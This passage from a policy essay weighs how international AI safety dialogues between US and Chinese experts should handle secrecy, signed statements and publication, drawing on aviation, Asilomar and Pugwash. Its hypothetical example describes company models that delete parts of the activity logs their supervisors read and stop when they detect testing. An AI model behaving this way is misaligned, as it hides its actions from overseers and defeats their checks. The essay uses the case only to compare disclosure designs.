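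The comparison with aviation is a good argument for openness. Aircraft manufacturers compete fiercely, but investigators publish the causes of crashes so that all of them can build safer aircraft. Nobody expects passengers to be satisfied that engineers discussed a fault in confidence. But a crash is hard to hide, whereas a company may be the only one to see how a model behaves in its own laboratory, and publicity could discourage it from reporting what it saw. Aviation partly solves this problem by letting American pilots report dangerous mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the reports. Participants in an AI dialogue could likewise publish the facts while keeping the speakers' names private.

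Biologists went further in 1975 by inviting journalists to their conference at Asilomar, California, on the hazards of recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Guest and colleagues recount that the main organiser, Paul Berg, thought this kept the conference from looking like a secretive meeting whose conclusions everybody else had to accept. The US National Institutes of Health adopted the conference's recommendations. Guest and colleagues nevertheless think confidentiality usually matters more than openness, except when a dialogue especially needs widespread legitimacy. That exception could cover many AI dialogues, because participants who demand shutdowns or market penalties are proposing rules for people they have not consulted.

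Asilomar was an easier case in one respect, because most of the biologists were discussing their own research and did not have to worry that anyone would accuse them of helping a hostile state.

### Demands to slow or ban development

Calogero expected hawks to stay away from Pugwash if it campaigned against their policies. A signed demand to slow AI could likewise keep away officials, company scientists and researchers who think the dangers are exaggerated. China-US Focus argues that scientists help depoliticise talks because academics tend to concentrate on technical problems instead of discussing existential risks in an alarmist way. A dialogue that becomes known for demanding a ban would probably lose some of this advantage.

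The evidence so far is mixed. A news report reposted on Slashdot says that Chinese officials took part in the 2024 Beijing dialogue, whose participants signed the red lines, and interprets their presence as tacit official endorsement. But governments can accept a ban on particular dangerous behaviour more easily than a general slowdown, which could make them fall behind rivals. The American government may have kept its distance from the dialogues because of their statements, or because it had other priorities.

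Strong demands can also attract unexpected supporters. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists both Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, among those who want to prohibit superintelligence. They disagree about most of American politics, but neither is a sceptic on this question, so their signatures do not show that sceptics would attend a dialogue that made the same demand.

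The signatories described the demand in different ways. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quotes Stuart Russell as saying it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. An official who sees the word "prohibition" in the headline may never read his explanation. Scientists who want a ban can sign a separate public appeal, as Bengio and Hinton did, and keep the dialogue to narrower questions. Sceptics can then attend without having to endorse or refuse a ban, though some will still object to the people involved.

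### Four possible designs

In a *fully closed* dialogue, participants issue no text, which makes it easier for company employees, officials and sceptics to attend. The format suits a first contact, a crisis or discussion of a weakness that criminals could exploit. Organisers can hide the list of participants from the public, although Guest and colleagues doubt that they could or should hide it from governments. The main objection is that nobody outside can tell whether the participants are solving a problem or protecting their employers. Secrecy can also reduce safety. If each country believes the other does not care about the risks, both may avoid precautions that would slow them down. A public summary could correct that belief.

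A *closed dialogue with a committee statement* follows current Pugwash practice and spares officials from having to endorse a text. It works if both sides trust the committee, and that trust takes time to build. A new AI committee might know too little without company scientists, but would look like an industry lobby if it had many of them. Members from third countries could help, though Guest and colleagues point out that many countries with leading AI experts are American allies. Another drawback of this format is that the public learns only what the committee thinks.

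If *willing individuals sign a statement* after a closed dialogue, as at IDAIS, governments can see which experts on each side accept it. This is useful when participants agree on something specific. But participants know from the start that they will be asked to sign, and may speak less freely as a result. A missing name can also attract attention. Organisers should promise in advance that future invitations will not depend on signing, and their own staff should not sign. Participants could attach short dissents, which would reduce the bias by omission that Calogero described.

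An *open* dialogue gives outsiders the best chance to correct mistakes, notice self-interest and raise concerns that the participants have missed. It suits published research and rules that would bind the public. It can also protect participants from accusations of secret dealing. However, companies would probably clear their employees' remarks beforehand, which would make the discussion less useful, and Chinese participants would find it harder to depart from their government's position.

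### A hypothetical example

Suppose that Anna, who works for an American AI developer, and Wei, who works for a Chinese one, attend the same dialogue. Each has found that their company's newest model sometimes deletes parts of the activity log that its supervisors read, but stops when it detects that someone is testing it. Each suspects a mistake in their own company's training. If they compared results, they would learn that the behaviour appears under two different training methods, so other developers should look for it too. But the exact instructions that trigger it could help criminals, and the training methods are trade secrets.

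| Design | Each other | Their employers | Their governments | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | That both have seen it and, with permission, how to test for it | That another developer has the problem, without a name | What the researchers or companies choose or have to report | Nothing |
| Committee statement | The same | The same | The same, plus the committee's warning | That the committee is worried about models that hide their actions |
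| Signed statement | Perhaps less, if they fear pressure to sign | The same, and whether their employee signed | That named experts from both countries confirm the danger | The warning and who supports it |
| Open | Only what their companies have cleared | Everything in the discussion | The same as the public | The cleared findings, which others can check |

In the fully closed dialogue, Anna and Wei can learn the most from each other, but each company might correct its own model and keep quiet. People would go on using both models without knowing about the fault. With only two companies in the room, the Chatham House Rule would not hide whose model Wei meant. A Chinese official could hear only that American models conceal their actions, and an American official only that Chinese models do. Each might then see an argument for a ban instead of a shared problem. Chinese rules also restrict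 what people may tell foreign organisations about undisclosed software vulnerabilities, and Wei would have to find out whether they cover this case.

A committee could warn other developers without identifying either company. It might write that researchers in more than one country had seen models hide their actions from supervisors. This would be enough to make a careful developer check its own models, but a sceptic could reasonably ask for evidence. A signed statement would be more convincing, especially to a government that distrusted the other side's experts. But if Anna signed, her employer might complain that she had exposed its model, and if she alone refused, competitors might guess the reason.

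The open design looks worst for Anna and Wei if they can demonstrate the behaviour only on their companies' secret models. Their employers might forbid them to speak, and then nobody else would learn about the behaviour. If they could reproduce it on a model that anyone can download, they could publish the test without revealing how their companies train their models, and researchers elsewhere could repeat it within days. They would then have little reason to keep the basic finding private, although they might still withhold the most dangerous instructions. Before choosing a closed session, organisers should therefore ask whether participants can share the finding without revealing company secrets.

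When they cannot, Anna and Wei could borrow a practice from computer security. Researchers who discover a flaw often tell the manufacturer privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, whether or not the manufacturer has repaired it. This would give the two companies time to investigate before the public learned which models were affected and how serious the problem was. If either model caused an accident in the meantime, one government could use the emergency contact points that Xiao proposes to explain to the other that it was not an attack.

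A fault that comes from training may take longer than 90 days to correct, but that gives people who rely on the model even more reason to know about it. Someone who works for neither company should control the publication date. The participants should agree on the waiting period before anyone reports a finding, because a company that knows its own model has the fault will want more time.
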